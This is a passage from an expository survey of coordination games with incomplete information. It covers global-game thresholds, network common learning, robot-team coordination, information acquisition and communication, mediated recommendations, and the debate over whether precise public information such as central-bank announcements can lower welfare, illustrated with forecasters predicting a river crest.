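When each agent sees just one signal and the errors are very small, Dahleh and colleagues give an exact formula for the range of possible thresholds. The range is centred on ½, and its width equals the chance that two agents picked at random see the same signal. For Ann, Bob and Carol, one pair in three shares a signal, so the width is ⅓. In a population of 1,000, split into groups of ten that each share a signal, the width is less than 0.01. If half of the 1,000 read one newsletter and the rest have private signals, the width is about 0.25. A source therefore sustains several equilibria in a large population only if it reaches a substantial fraction of the people.

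### Neighbours who all know the answer

Sharing can also be geographical, with each agent learning what people near her have seen. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026), agents sit on an infinite network and care only about their direct neighbours. The state is high or low with equal probability. The risky action yields α if the state is high and all of an agent's neighbours also take it, and −β otherwise. The safe action always yields zero. An agent should therefore take the risky action only if she believes both conditions hold with probability at least q = β/(α + β).

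Each agent starts with a yes-or-no signal that is right with probability p. Before acting, she learns the signals of everyone within r steps of her, where r is the *observation radius*. As r grows, every agent becomes practically certain of the state. Everyone playing safe is always an equilibrium, so the open question is whether another equilibrium exists in which agents nearly always take the risk when the state is high.

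On a line there is none if q is above p, however large r is. Two neighbours on a line see the same signals except for one each. Suppose an agent far down the line has seen mostly bad signals and plays safe. Whatever her neighbour has seen, the signal he is missing has a probability of at least 1 − p of being the value that makes her play safe. He can therefore be at most p sure that she will take the risk, which is less than q, so he plays safe too. The same argument applies to his neighbour, and so on along the line to agents who share no signals with the first. They play safe even if every signal they have seen is good. With signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, this happens whenever the possible loss is more than four times the possible gain.

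A two-dimensional grid gives the opposite result. At a radius of 50, an agent on a grid sees 5,101 signals, and each neighbour sees 101 that she does not. She cannot predict any one of these, but if the state is high and p is 0.8, she can expect about 81 of them to be good, give or take 4. On a line with the same radius, each neighbour sees only one signal that she does not, so her uncertainty about that neighbour cannot average out.

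For the grid, Rospuskova and colleagues build an equilibrium in which an agent takes the risk only if good signals are common in every large region that she and some group of others all observe. A high overall count of good signals is not enough, because her neighbours, and their neighbours, see different parts of her evidence. When the state is high, the condition almost always holds at a large radius, and an agent who sees it hold is nearly sure that it holds for her neighbours too. Rospuskova and colleagues call this outcome *network common learning* if it can be achieved for every q below 1.

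The general theorem has three requirements. When an agent sees all of a large region but her neighbour sees only part of it, the part hidden from the neighbour must grow at least in proportion to r. The number of such regions must not grow exponentially with r, and agents must see roughly equal numbers of signals. If q is high enough, coordination fails on any network that contains a long path along which each step adds only a bounded number of new signals. The paper leaves open what happens on the many networks that meet neither the theorem's requirements nor this condition for failure.

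The grid's advantage depends on agents having a state to learn. Rospuskova and colleagues contrast their result with work by Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz on agents who only need to agree, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. A line can do better than a grid in that setting.

### Teams of robots

Engineers have used global games to let robots decide for themselves whether to take on a task. *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2023) treats the difficulty of the task as the state, and each robot receives a noisy reading of it from a remote server. In a team of N robots, a robot that engages earns λ/N for each other robot that engages, minus the difficulty. A robot that stays out earns nothing.

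If the other robots all use one threshold, a robot's best reply is also a threshold strategy, which is to engage when the reading is low enough. When almost nothing is known about the difficulty beforehand, the equilibrium threshold is

(λ/2)(1 − 1/N)

With λ = 1 this is 0.25 for two robots and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 in very large teams.

Vasconcelos and Touri measure *coordination efficiency* by the average probability that a robot does what a fully informed robot would do, using the threshold above. For robots that do have prior information, they compare the equilibrium threshold with a *certainty-equivalent* rule, under which a robot estimates the difficulty and then acts as if the estimate were exact. For a very large team with λ = 1, an average difficulty of zero, and variances of 1 for both the difficulty and the noise, their formulas give these values.

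| Rule | Engages if the reading is below | Coordination efficiency | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.44 | 77.6% | 0.92 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 1.00 | 78.7% | 0.85 |

The certainty-equivalent robots coordinate slightly better than the equilibrium robots but earn less, which Vasconcelos and Touri call surprising. Much of the surprise comes from measuring coordination by whether robots match the informed robot's action. The certainty-equivalent rule picks the action the informed robot is more likely to take, so no rule based on a single reading can score higher. But the informed robot is cautious and stays out of a task of difficulty 0.7, even though a large team would earn 0.3 each if every robot engaged. Equilibrium robots that take on such a task together lose efficiency points for a profitable decision. The measure also doesn't capture whether the robots act alike,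 since robots that all make the same mistake score zero.

Vasconcelos and Touri also derive an upper limit on efficiency for any rule that all the robots share, given the noise in their readings. A designer can use this limit to work out how clear the server's signal must be for a desired level of coordination to be possible. Their 2025 paper replaces normally distributed errors with random counts, such as the photons that reach an optical sensor or the signalling molecules that reach a bacterium. They give a condition under which threshold equilibria still exist, but do not show that there is only one.

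In *Strategic multi-task coordination over regular networks of robots* (Wei and Vasconcelos, 2022), each robot chooses between two tasks and is rewarded for choosing the same one as its neighbours. When two robots in a team of ten have four neighbours each and know how difficult both tasks are, they can settle on either task as long as the difficulties differ by no more than 2.5. If the robots have noisy readings of the difficulties and no useful prior information, each choosing the task that looks easier is an equilibrium.

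Wei and Vasconcelos compute approximate equilibria for ten robots with prior information. When each robot has four or more neighbours, it takes task 1 if its reading for that task is below about 1.2 times its reading for task 2. When each has only one neighbour, the computed rule raises that threshold by about 20. Readings typically vary by less than 2, so in practice the robots always take task 1. Always taking task 2 would be just as stable, because a robot in this case would choose a different task from its neighbour only if it expected the difficulties to differ by more than 10.

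## Which information agents gather and share

The signals on the river are either private or fully public, but most information lies in between. Suppose Ines and Tom hear the weather service's forecast of the crest over a crackling radio. Any error in the forecast reaches them both, but each mishears the figure differently. *On the Sources and Value of Information* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) describes such a source with two variances. The *shared variance*, κ², measures the source's error, which everyone receives. The *individual variance*, ξ², measures the error each agent adds in receiving the information. A public signal has ξ² = 0, and a private signal has κ² = 0.

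In equilibrium, the weight on each source is proportional to

1 / ((1 − r)κ² + ξ²)

Myatt and Wallace obtain this from a convenient property of the large-population game. Agents who each pursue their own payoff arrive at the weights that minimise a single quantity:

(1 − r)E[(a_i − θ)²] + rE[(a_i − ā)²]

A source with weight w adds w²(κ² + ξ²) to the first expectation. It adds only w²ξ² to the second, because its shared error moves everyone's action together. Its total contribution is w²((1 − r)κ² + ξ²). Minimising the sum of these contributions over all sources, with weights that add up to one, gives the formula. Shared error only makes it harder to match the state, while individual error also makes it harder to match the other agents.

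The table applies the formula to three sources, each with a total variance of 1.

| Source | κ² | ξ² | Weight at r = 0 | Weight at r = 0.5 | Weight at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Half shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Not shared | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Agents put less weight on the half-shared source as r rises, even though it helps them coordinate, because the fully shared source helps them more. Slight mishearing can therefore greatly reduce a public source's influence when agents care a great deal about matching.

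With one public and one private signal, the formula gives the same rule as before. It assumes linear rules, normal errors that are independent across sources, and no prior information about the state, although a shared prior can be treated as another fully shared source. If two newspapers copy the same agency report, their errors are not independent, and a reader who applied the formula would rely on the pair too much. As with two signals, the size of the group does not affect the weights.

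### Clear sources and accurate ones

In *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games*, Myatt and Wallace (2012) let players decide how much costly attention to give each source of information. They find that players attend to the clearest sources, even if those sources are inaccurate.

Suppose Ines and Tom each have one hour to read. The bulletin has a shared standard error of 20 centimetres, and an hour's reading leaves an individual standard error of 10. A hydrologist's report gives the exact crest but is so badly written that an hour's reading leaves an individual standard error of 30. For both documents, halving the reading time doubles the individual variance.

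If both forecasters spend the whole hour on the bulletin, either one can reduce the penalty by 2w(400(1 − r) + 100) by moving a small weight w from the bulletin to the report. Even with the best split of the hour, this also adds 600w in individual error. The two amounts are equal at r = ½, so both forecasters spend some time on the report when r is lower and ignore it when r is higher, even though it is perfectly accurate. The report's accuracy doesn't affect the cutoff, because a few minutes with any source leave so much individual error that the source's own error hardly matters.

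In *Clarity trumps content*, Banerjee, Qu and Zhao experimentally tested this prediction using two equally informative sources. One was easier to understand but less precise about the state than the other. As predicted, players with strong incentives to match one another neglected the less clear source.

### Why agents want to know what others know

Agents may also have to decide whether to obtain information. *Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2008) shows that when agents want to match one another's actions, information becomes more valuable to each agent as the others acquire more of it.

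Suppose old records show that crests average 400 centimetres with a standard deviation of 20, and that Ines and Tom have no other evidence. Each can pay to call an engineer who knows tomorrow's crest exactly, and neither sees whether the other calls. The coordination weight r is one half. If the crest will be 440 and Tom hasn't called, he publishes 400, so the best figure for Ines is 420. If he has called and expects that she has too, he publishes 440, and her best figure is also 440. Her best figure therefore moves twice as far from 400 when Tom calls. Because penalties are squared, calling is then worth four times as much to her, on average 400 points instead of 100.

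If making a call deducts 150 points from a forecaster's score, there is one equilibrium in which both forecasters call and another in which neither does. Both are better off when they both call, because each loses 150 points instead of facing an expected penalty of 200. But a forecaster who expects the other not to call would lose 150 points by calling and save only 100.

In *Information Choice Technologies*, Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012) show more generally that if agents can either learn the state exactly or learn nothing, there are several equilibria whenever the cost of learning lies between (1 − r)²/τ_s and 1/τ_s, where τ_s is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. For the forecasters, this range is 100 to 400 points at r = 0.5 and 4 to 400 points at r = 0.9.

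The information doesn't have to be common for this effect to arise. If other agents have better private gauges, their average action follows the crest more closely, so an agent who learns about the crest also learns more about what they will do. But private information usually leads to a single equilibrium if agents can choose any level of precision. In 2006 slides for *Knowing What Others Know*, Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006) give the value of a little more private precision when everyone has chosen τ_x:

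[(1 − r) / ((1 − r)τ_x + τ_s)]²

This value falls as τ_x rises, so if the marginal cost of precision never falls, the two can be equal at only one level of τ_x.

Public information works differently, and Hellwig and Veldkamp compare it to a newspaper that everyone reads from the beginning. An agent who stops before the others misses something they all know. If she reads further than they do, what she learns is effectively private. The value of reading on therefore drops suddenly at the point where the others stop. Without private signals, it falls to (1 − r)² of its previous level, which is a quarter at r = 0.5 and a hundredth at r = 0.9.

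Suppose each page of a long bulletin is as precise as the old records and takes 16 points of effort to read. At r = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which everyone stops after the same number of pages, for any number from one and a half to four. Once the forecasters have chosen how much to read, there is only one equilibrium in the figures they publish.

Shared errors alone do not produce multiple equilibria. Myatt and Wallace's attention model has sources with shared errors but only one linear equilibrium. Hellwig and colleagues explain that agents in this model choose how closely to listen, and the value of listening more closely changes smoothly. By contrast, a newspaper reader chooses whether to read the next piece of news, whose value depends on whether others have read it.

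Firms that set prices face a similar choice about when to review their costs and demand. In Hellwig and Veldkamp's model, firms want to review when their competitors do, so they may all choose the same date. Prices then don't respond to a change in the money supply until that date, when they all jump together. Economists had used differences in firms' information to explain why prices adjust gradually, but those differences may disappear when firms choose their own information.

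Agents who want to act differently from others look for information that others lack. In the market where price equals demand minus average output, a firm that alone learns of a rise in demand expands by the full amount of the rise. If every firm learns of it, each expands by half as much and gains a quarter as much from the information. Szkup and Trevino point out that in quadratic games, agents who want to match actions always value information more when others acquire it, but in global games this holds only under certain conditions.

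The number of players can also matter. Denti (2016) lets players choose how closely their signals are correlated with the state and with one another's signals. In coordination games, players have a strong incentive to learn what the others know, which Denti uses to explain how bank runs and currency crises begin. The incentive weakens as the number of players grows and each becomes less important. In standard quadratic games, swings in behaviour unrelated to the state then disappear.

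### Paying to speak and to listen

Agents learn much of what they know from one another. In *Communication and influence*, Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2015) study agents who each have their own *local state*. Suppose Ines and Tom now work on different rivers, and neither river's crest is evidence about the other's. Each wants a forecast that is close to both the local crest and the other's forecast.

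Before learning anything, each agent decides how much to spend on speaking clearly to the other and on listening carefully. Each then learns its local crest exactly and receives a message equal to the other's crest plus a speaking error and a listening error. Spending more makes these errors smaller. The model allows messages to be unclear but does not allow lies. Finally, both agents publish their figures.

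The solution works backwards from the figures. Agent i's action is a weighted sum of her own state and the messages she receives, and the weight b_ij on agent j's message measures j's influence on her. Any noise in that message enters her action multiplied by b_ij. She loses from the noise in every part of her payoff, because it moves her away from both her own state and everyone she wants to match. If her payoff weights add up to one and listening precision costs k_p² per unit, her best listening precision is

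b_ij / k_p

Agent j loses from the same noise only to the extent that he wants to match her, g_ji. If speaking precision costs k_r² per unit, his best choice is

√g_ji × b_ij / k_r

The more agent i relies on the message, the more effort i and the sender put into it, which makes it more reliable. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues reduce these interactions to a system of linear equations with one solution, provided communication takes little enough effort.

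Suppose r is one half, crests typically differ from their normal level by a metre, and k_p and k_r are both 0.05 when distances are in metres. Tonight Tom's crest is 60 centimetres above normal and Ines's is at its normal level. If communication were free, Tom would publish 40 centimetres above normal and Ines 20. With these costs, Tom publishes about 35 on average and Ines about 10.

Each forecaster chooses a listening precision of about 3.4 and a speaking precision of about 2.4. A planner maximising their total payoff would raise all four precisions to about 5.5. The forecasters put too little effort into communicating because clearer messages also benefit the other person. They cut back most on speaking, since a speaker gains only if the listener acts on the message. The gap between speaking and listening widens in larger groups. If each of ten agents spreads a coordination weight of 0.9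 evenly over the others, speaking precision is about a third of listening precision. This result depends on agents speaking to one person at a time. When one email can reach everyone for the same effort, Calvó-Armengol and colleagues find that the two precisions are about equal.

Close ties within a group also affect how it communicates with outsiders. In an example with three agents, two come to care more about matching each other and less about matching the third, so they put less effort into speaking to the outsider. At first, the outsider listens more carefully, because each insider's state now affects both insiders' actions, and so the insiders' influence on the outsider rises. It eventually falls as they explain themselves less and less.

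Calvó-Armengol and colleagues measure an agent's overall influence by adding up how much all agents' actions change when her local state rises by one unit. As coordination becomes far more important than adaptation and communication costs fall even faster, an agent's relative influence approaches her eigenvector centrality multiplied by the ratio of her adaptation motive to her coordination motive. The ratio appears because an agent who ignores her local state gives others no reason to learn about it. If the ratio is the same for everyone, relative influence depends only on centrality.

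In a numerical example, four agents have equal coordination motives. Three of them each place four-sevenths of their coordination weight on the fourth, whose share of the total influence approaches 36 per cent. The agent whom the others least want to match receives only a seventh from each, and her share approaches 12.5 per cent. The shares are already close to these limits when each agent's adaptation motive is as strong as her weakest wish to match another agent.

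The result also offers an explanation for Melville Dalton's finding, in a study of an American chemical plant published in 1959, that middle managers who had formed cliques with their workers were more influential than top managers. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues show that strong ties within a team can make its head more influential than anyone else in the organisation, including her own superior. If ties follow the same pattern at every level, influence in the model comes from the top, as Max Weber expected in a bureaucracy.

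### Why an agent might keep quiet

Communication can fail even if it costs nothing. Murayama considers an agent who has an extra signal and decides, before seeing its value, whether to make it public or keep it to herself. Because she decides beforehand, others can't infer anything about the signal's value from her silence.

Suppose that Ann, the newcomer, is the only one with access to the bulletin. Bob and Carol still put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other, and Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob. All three gauges have a standard error of 10 centimetres and the bulletin's is about 44, so each gauge is again 19 times as precise as the bulletin. Murayama's formulas give these expected penalties.

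| Ann's choice | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bulletin private | 115 | 195 | 195 | 505 |
| Makes it public | 161 | 71 | 71 | 304 |

If Ann publishes the bulletin, Bob and Carol again give it about half the weight in their figures. Bob's typical miss rises from 10 centimetres to about 23, which he accepts in return for being much closer to Carol. Ann doesn't care about matching Carol. She wants to be close to both the crest and Bob, which is harder when Bob's figure is typically further from the crest. She therefore keeps the bulletin to herself, which reduces her own penalty by 46 points but adds 247 to Bob's and Carol's combined.

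An agent's silence is inefficient in this way when two conditions hold. Sharing must make her worse off, which typically happens when her centrality is low compared with that of the neighbours she wants to match. Sharing must also make the group as a whole better off, which typically requires that no highly central agent has too many others trying to match her. The second condition would fail if there were six or more newcomers like Ann. The newcomers' combined losses would then exceed what Bob and Carol gained, and silence would be better for the group. (A public signal can also harm a group when an outside authority releases it.)

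If Bob and Carol could pay Ann to publish the bulletin, all three could gain. Murayama's model does not include such payments.

### What an outside informer can achieve

Someone outside the group often decides what its members learn, and an analyst may not know what they have learned. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) asked which predictions hold whatever the agents know. They imagined an informer who knows everything and privately recommends an action to each agent. If each agent finds it best to follow the recommendation, given what the recommendation reveals, the outcome is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. Whatever information the agents have, the informer could have recommended the actions they choose. A prediction that holds in every Bayes correlated equilibrium therefore holds whatever the agents know.

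In the matching game, an agent follows a recommendation if it equals (1 − r) times the state she then expects plus r times the action she then expects from the other agent. Multiplying this condition by her action's distance from its average, and averaging over many nights, gives

Var(a_i) = (1 − r)Cov(a_i, θ) + r Cov(a_i, a_j)

Suppose the crest has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and r is one half. An analyst observes that each forecaster's figures have a standard deviation of 15 centimetres and that the two forecasters' figures have a correlation of 0.8. The equation then implies a correlation of 0.9 between each forecaster's figures and the crest, whether the forecasters used gauges, bulletins or telephone calls. It also implies that the standard deviation of their figures can't exceed that of the crest. These conclusions require the analyst to know r, and the forecasters to share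 a prior and play an equilibrium.

An informer may also have aims of her own, and *information design* studies which signals serve them best. According to *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026), Miyashita and Ui show that in quadratic games with a normally distributed state, an informer loses nothing by using only normally distributed signals. She then only has to choose the variances and covariances of the agents' actions and the state. Her objective and the conditions under which agents follow her recommendations are both linear in these numbers, which must also form a valid covariance matrix. This makes her problem a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve efficiently.

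Firms sometimes earn more when their information is deliberately noisy. Suppose many firms sell a product whose price is θ minus three times average output, and producing q units costs q²/2. Demand, θ, has a standard deviation of 12, and a trade association that knows θ wants to raise the firms' profits. If it announces θ, each firm produces a quarter of θ and gains 4.5 on average compared with having no information. If it instead gives each firm a separate reading of θ, with an independent error that has twice the variance of θ, the average gain is 6. No other way of informing the firms raises their profits more. The separate errors make the firms less likely to expand together and drive down the price.

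The trade association in this example knows the state, but many intermediaries must get their information from the agents. Ines and Tom would have no reason to lie to such an intermediary. If both reported their gauge readings honestly and learned each other's, they would publish the same best estimate, and neither could do better by lying. Competing firms do have reasons to lie. Dai and Merotto mention RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents.

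In Dai and Merotto's model, each player has a private characteristic, such as a firm's cost, that is independent of everyone else's. Players report to a mediator, who knows only what they report and privately recommends an action to each. A player can lie in her report and then ignore the recommendation. The mediator can't pay for honest reports, so she can reward them only with more informative recommendations.

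Communication is impossible if players who want to take higher actions gain less when others do so. One example is firms that set prices and privately know their costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge more, but it gains less when its rivals charge more, because it earns a smaller margin on each extra customer. If costs affected the mediator's advice, a firm that reported high costs would on average face higher rival prices, since its rivals want to raise their prices when it raises its own. But firms with low costs gain the most from high rival prices, so they would claim to have high costs.

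Firms that privately know their demand are in a different position, because a firm with strong demand both wants to charge more and gains at least as much as a firm with weak demand when rivals charge more. Such firms can communicate honestly if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 20 and would sell 20 units on average if both prices were zero. A firm's demand falls by half a unit when its own price rises by 1, and rises by a quarter of a unit when its rival's price rises by 1. The weakest demand must then be more than 12 units below the average. If the unit cost were 10, it would have to be more than 14 units below, because higher margins make it more tempting to push up the rival's price.

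When this condition holds, Dai and Merotto construct a simple scheme that works. Each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes sends all of them a blue message. Otherwise she sends a red one. A firm that reports low demand can learn from the colour, but on average it faces lower rival prices. A firm that reports high demand always sees red and learns nothing more, but its rivals charge more on average. Firms with low demand prefer the information, while firms with high demand prefer the higher rival prices.

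Public announcements by the firms would not achieve this. A firm's announcement would affect its rivals' prices but not what it learned from their announcements, so every firm would announce whatever raised rival prices most. Even with a mediator, the firms cannot do as well as they could if she knew their demand directly. If she disclosed every report, a firm would get the same information whatever it reported, so it would have no reward for honesty. When communication works, it raises the firms' expected profits but hurts consumers, who face higher prices when they want a product most.

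These results apply only partly to agents who want to match one another, because the penalty for a mismatch includes the square of the others' actions, and payoffs in Dai and Merotto's main model have no such term. Adding this term does not make communication possible where the main model rules it out, and where communication is possible, it does not always help. In one of their examples with the term, the mediator in effect tells each of two players whether the other's characteristic is above or below average. Both players report honestly and follow the advice, but their actions become more spread out, and every type of player ends up worse off than if nobody had communicated.

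## When public information makes a group worse off

A more precise bulletin gives forecasters better evidence about the crest, but it also makes them rely more on a source whose errors they all share. Morris and Shin proved that the second effect can outweigh the first and leave a group further from the truth than before. Whether the group is then worse off depends on how much it benefits from agreement.

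### Better evidence, worse actions

In Morris and Shin's population game, the contest to match others has no net winners, so they measure welfare only by how far actions lie from the state. Agent i misses the state by bε_y + (1 − b)ε_i, which makes the average squared miss

L = b²/τ_y + (1 − b)²/τ_x

Putting in the equilibrium weight, b = τ_y/(τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x), gives

L = [τ_y + (1 − r)²τ_x] / [τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x]²

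and the slope with respect to public precision is

dL/dτ_y = [(2r − 1)(1 − r)τ_x − τ_y] / [τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x]³

A slightly more precise public signal therefore increases the average miss when r is above ½ and

τ_x/τ_y > 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r))

The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is zero at r = ½ and r = 1 and peaks at ⅛ when r = ¾, so the ratio on the right is never below 8. However strongly agents want to match, a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one.

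Consider a large population of forecasters with r = ¾, whose gauges have a standard error of 10 centimetres. Without a bulletin, they publish their gauge readings, and the average squared miss is 100 square centimetres.

| Bulletin's precision relative to a gauge | Bulletin's standard error (cm) | Equilibrium weight on bulletin | Average squared miss | Same, if all published best estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
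| No bulletin | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/40 | 63 | 0.09 | 116 | 98 |
| 1/8 | 28 | 0.33 | 133 | 89 |
| 1/2 | 14 | 0.67 | 100 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 68 | 50 |

If forecasters kept the same weight on the bulletin, cutting its standard error from 63 to 28 centimetres would reduce their average squared forecast error from 116 to 89. Instead, they more than triple the weight because each expects the others to rely on the bulletin more, and the average squared forecast error rises to 133. Further improvements help once the bulletin is more than an eighth as precise as a gauge, but the average does not return to 116 until the bulletin is half as precise as a gauge.

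The break-even point comes from comparing L with 1/τ_x, the average squared miss without any public signal. After cancelling, a public signal is worse than none when

τ_y < (2r − 1)τ_x

This range is wider than the one in which small improvements in precision do harm. At r = ¾, a bulletin between an eighth and a half as precise as a gauge is worse than no bulletin, but making it more precise would help.

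More precise private signals always reduce the miss in this model, as does a more precise public signal when agents have no private ones. Morris and Shin concluded that an official body facing a well-informed public should publish either very precise information or nothing. If its precision has an upper limit, the best choice is always either to publish at that limit or to publish nothing. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile.

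An official who cares only about the average action has even more reason to dislike public signals, because averaging cancels the errors in private signals but not the error in a public one. Morris and Shin call their example of this simplistic, because real private signals often draw on the same underlying information, so their errors would not cancel.

### The dispute over central banks

Svensson (2006), in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepted the mathematics but disagreed with the many readers who took the result as a warning to central banks to say less. The factor of 8 applies only at r = ¾, and it rises to 10⅔ at r = ⅝ or ⅞. A central bank spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. He therefore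 thought it extremely unlikely that the bank's information could be eight times noisier than an individual's.

Svensson treats equal precision as a conservative assumption. Even at equal precision, agents do better with the public signal than without it, because 2r − 1 is always below 1. He adds that nobody can abolish public information, so a good bulletin should realistically be compared with a poor one rather than with none. If the forecasters in the table already had public evidence 1/40 as precise as a gauge, they would gain from an improvement that raised its precision above about 0.34 times a gauge's precision, rather than 0.5 times.

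Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but pointed out that the break-even precision is high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, for example, the public signal must be at least nine-tenths as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal. Whether a given announcement is precise enough is an empirical question.

They also questioned the assumption that the signals' errors are independent. A central bank that studies the market may pick up the market's mistakes. In their example, two agents share an error z, which represents a flawed conventional wisdom, and r is one half. The bank can observe one reading of the state that contains z and another that does not. If the two readings are equally precise, announcing their average doubles the precision of the public signal. But the average squared miss is then 0.39, compared with 0.35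 if the bank ignores the reading that contains z.

Svensson also replied to this example, arguing that if the bank got its contaminated reading by averaging many private signals, that reading would contain only half of z and be four times as precise as the other reading. Announcing the bank's best estimate would then cut the miss to 0.20, compared with 0.35 from ignoring the contaminated reading. The case for holding back therefore depends on how badly the bank's sources are contaminated.

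Central banks also act on what they know, such as by changing interest rates to offset a fall in demand. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added such a policymaker to Morris and Shin's model and found that disclosure always lowers welfare, however precise the public and private information is. Suppose the bank's reading and each private reading have an error variance of 100, and r is ¾. If the bank announces its reading, agents can predict its policy exactly and adjust to it, so the average squared miss is 68, the same as if the bank announced its reading but left policy unchanged. If the bank keeps its reading secret and offsets half of the shock it sees, each agent responds to half of her own reading. Together, the bank's action and the agent's give the two readings equal weight, and the average squared miss is 50, the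 lowest possible with this information.

This works because agents cannot overreact to a signal they never see. It requires the bank to commit to its rule in advance and the agents to act before they observe its policy. If everyone could see an interest-rate decision first, it would reveal the bank's reading.

The result also changes when agents pay for their private information. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, starts from Colombo and Femminis's finding that more precise public information always raises welfare if each unit of private precision costs the same amount, c. At r = ¾, for example, each extra unit of public precision leads agents to buy four fewer units of private precision. They lose 3c from worse actions but save 4c on information. If each additional unit of private precision costs more than the last, agents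 cut back less and save less, so public information can again reduce welfare. When the cost rises with the square of precision, this harm is possible only if r is above ¾. For costs that rise more and more steeply, the threshold falls towards Morris and Shin's ½.

### Too much coordination or too little

Svensson's criticism concerns how precise signals are, but the result also depends on a welfare measure that gives agreement no value. Angeletos and Pavan worked out what happens under other measures. Suppose the group loses v for each unit of volatility, the variance of the shared error, and d for each unit of dispersion, the variance of individual errors. Its loss is then

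v b²/τ_y + d(1 − b)²/τ_x

and the best weight on the public signal is

b = τ_y / (τ_y + (v/d)τ_x)

This is the equilibrium rule with v/d in place of 1 − r. The group would therefore do best if its members acted as though their coordination weight were

r* = 1 − v/d

Angeletos and Pavan call r* the *socially optimal degree of coordination* and r, the weight that agents actually use, the *equilibrium degree of coordination*. Agents rely too much on the public signal if r is above r*, and too little if it is below.

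In Morris and Shin's contest, dispersion and volatility reduce the group's welfare equally, so r* is zero and any wish to match is excessive. If the same large population benefits from closeness instead of competing for it, dispersion has a weight of 1 in the group's loss and volatility has a weight of only 1 − r. Then r* equals r, and the agents use their information as well as a planner could without pooling it. More precise public or private signals always help them. Their decision rule is the same as in the contest, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether they coordinate too much.

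Ines and Tom coordinate too little. When Ines moves her figure towards the bulletin, it tends to end up closer to Tom's. This reduces his penalty, but she has no reason to take that into account. At r = ½, their combined penalty would be lowest if both acted as though r were ⅔.

Firms also coordinate too little when one firm's investment makes investing more profitable for others. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, a firm that invests k earns k times a return of (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment, and pays a cost of k²/2. The firms' coordination weight is a, but r*, the weight that would be best for them as a group, is 2a. Volatility does little harm to the group because, when all the firms invest too much together, each raises the others' returns. They would therefore do better to follow public announcements more closely, even though observers might already call the resulting swings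 in investment excessive.

Firms that sell similar products and set their own prices may also coordinate too weakly, because consumers lose when prices differ for no good reason. Angeletos and Pavan use this to explain why Christian Hellwig found that public information always raises welfare in a model of such firms. When firms instead choose quantities, and each wants its quantity to differ from the others', they rely too little on private information to maximise their joint profits, so a public forecast of demand can lower those profits.

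### Accuracy and commonality

A more precise public signal raises both the *accuracy* and the *commonality* of agents' information. Angeletos and Pavan define accuracy as the precision of an agent's best estimate, which is τ_x + τ_y here. Commonality is the correlation between two agents' errors when both make their best estimates, and equals τ_y/(τ_x + τ_y), or 1 − γ. A more precise private signal raises accuracy but lowers commonality.

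The harm in the table comes from the increase in commonality. A bulletin an eighth as precise as a gauge raises accuracy by an eighth, which on its own would reduce the average squared miss from 100 to 89. But it also raises commonality from zero to one-ninth, which at r = ¾ multiplies the average squared miss by 1.5, to 133. Further increases in commonality raise the miss until commonality reaches 0.2. Beyond that point they lower it, because agents who share nearly all their evidence have little private information left to neglect.

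Angeletos and Pavan prove that greater accuracy always helps if fully informed agents would choose the best actions for the group. Public information can then do harm only through commonality. If agents also want to match and r* is at least r, commonality helps too, so public information is always good for the group.

More accurate information can do harm when even fully informed agents would choose badly. Suppose an investment of size k costs k²/2 and returns θk to the investor but only (1 − λ)θk to society. Investors have no motive to match each other, and θ averages zero. Investors who learn more about θ respond to it more strongly. If V is the variance of their estimates, society gains (1 − λ)V from better-timed investment and pays V/2 in extra costs. The net effect, (½ − λ)V, is negative when λ is above ½, whether the information is public or private. Angeletos and Pavan therefore suggest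 that a central bank may do well to be vague about shocks that make private and social returns differ, and clear about other shocks.

### When a few agents set the pace

Murayama counts every part of every agent's payoff, including the benefits of matching, and still finds that public information can make a group worse off. In his model, the harm comes from differences in who wants to match whom.

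A public signal changes agent j's expected squared miss by (1 − γ)/τ_x times c_j(c_j − 2), where c_j is her Katz-Bonacich centrality. The signal therefore leaves her further from the state, on average, if her centrality exceeds 2. In the population game every agent's centrality is 1/(1 − rγ), which exceeds 2 exactly when τ_y < (2r − 1)τ_x. This is Morris and Shin's break-even condition.

An agent with a centrality above 2 may still gain, because she moves closer to the neighbours she wants to match. Adding up all the effects on agent i, the signal changes her expected payoff by

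((1 − γ)/τ_x) × [c_i² − Σ_j g_ij c_j(c_j − 2)]

The term c_i² combines the change in her own accuracy with the benefit of moving together with her neighbours. The sum is the cost of her neighbours' larger misses, which make them harder to match. She loses from the public signal if and only if

c_i² < Σ_j g_ij c_j(c_j − 2)

An agent is therefore at risk when her own centrality is low and she wants to match neighbours whose centrality is high.

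If every out-degree equals d, the bracket is the same for everyone:

(1 + d − 2γd²)/(1 − γd)²

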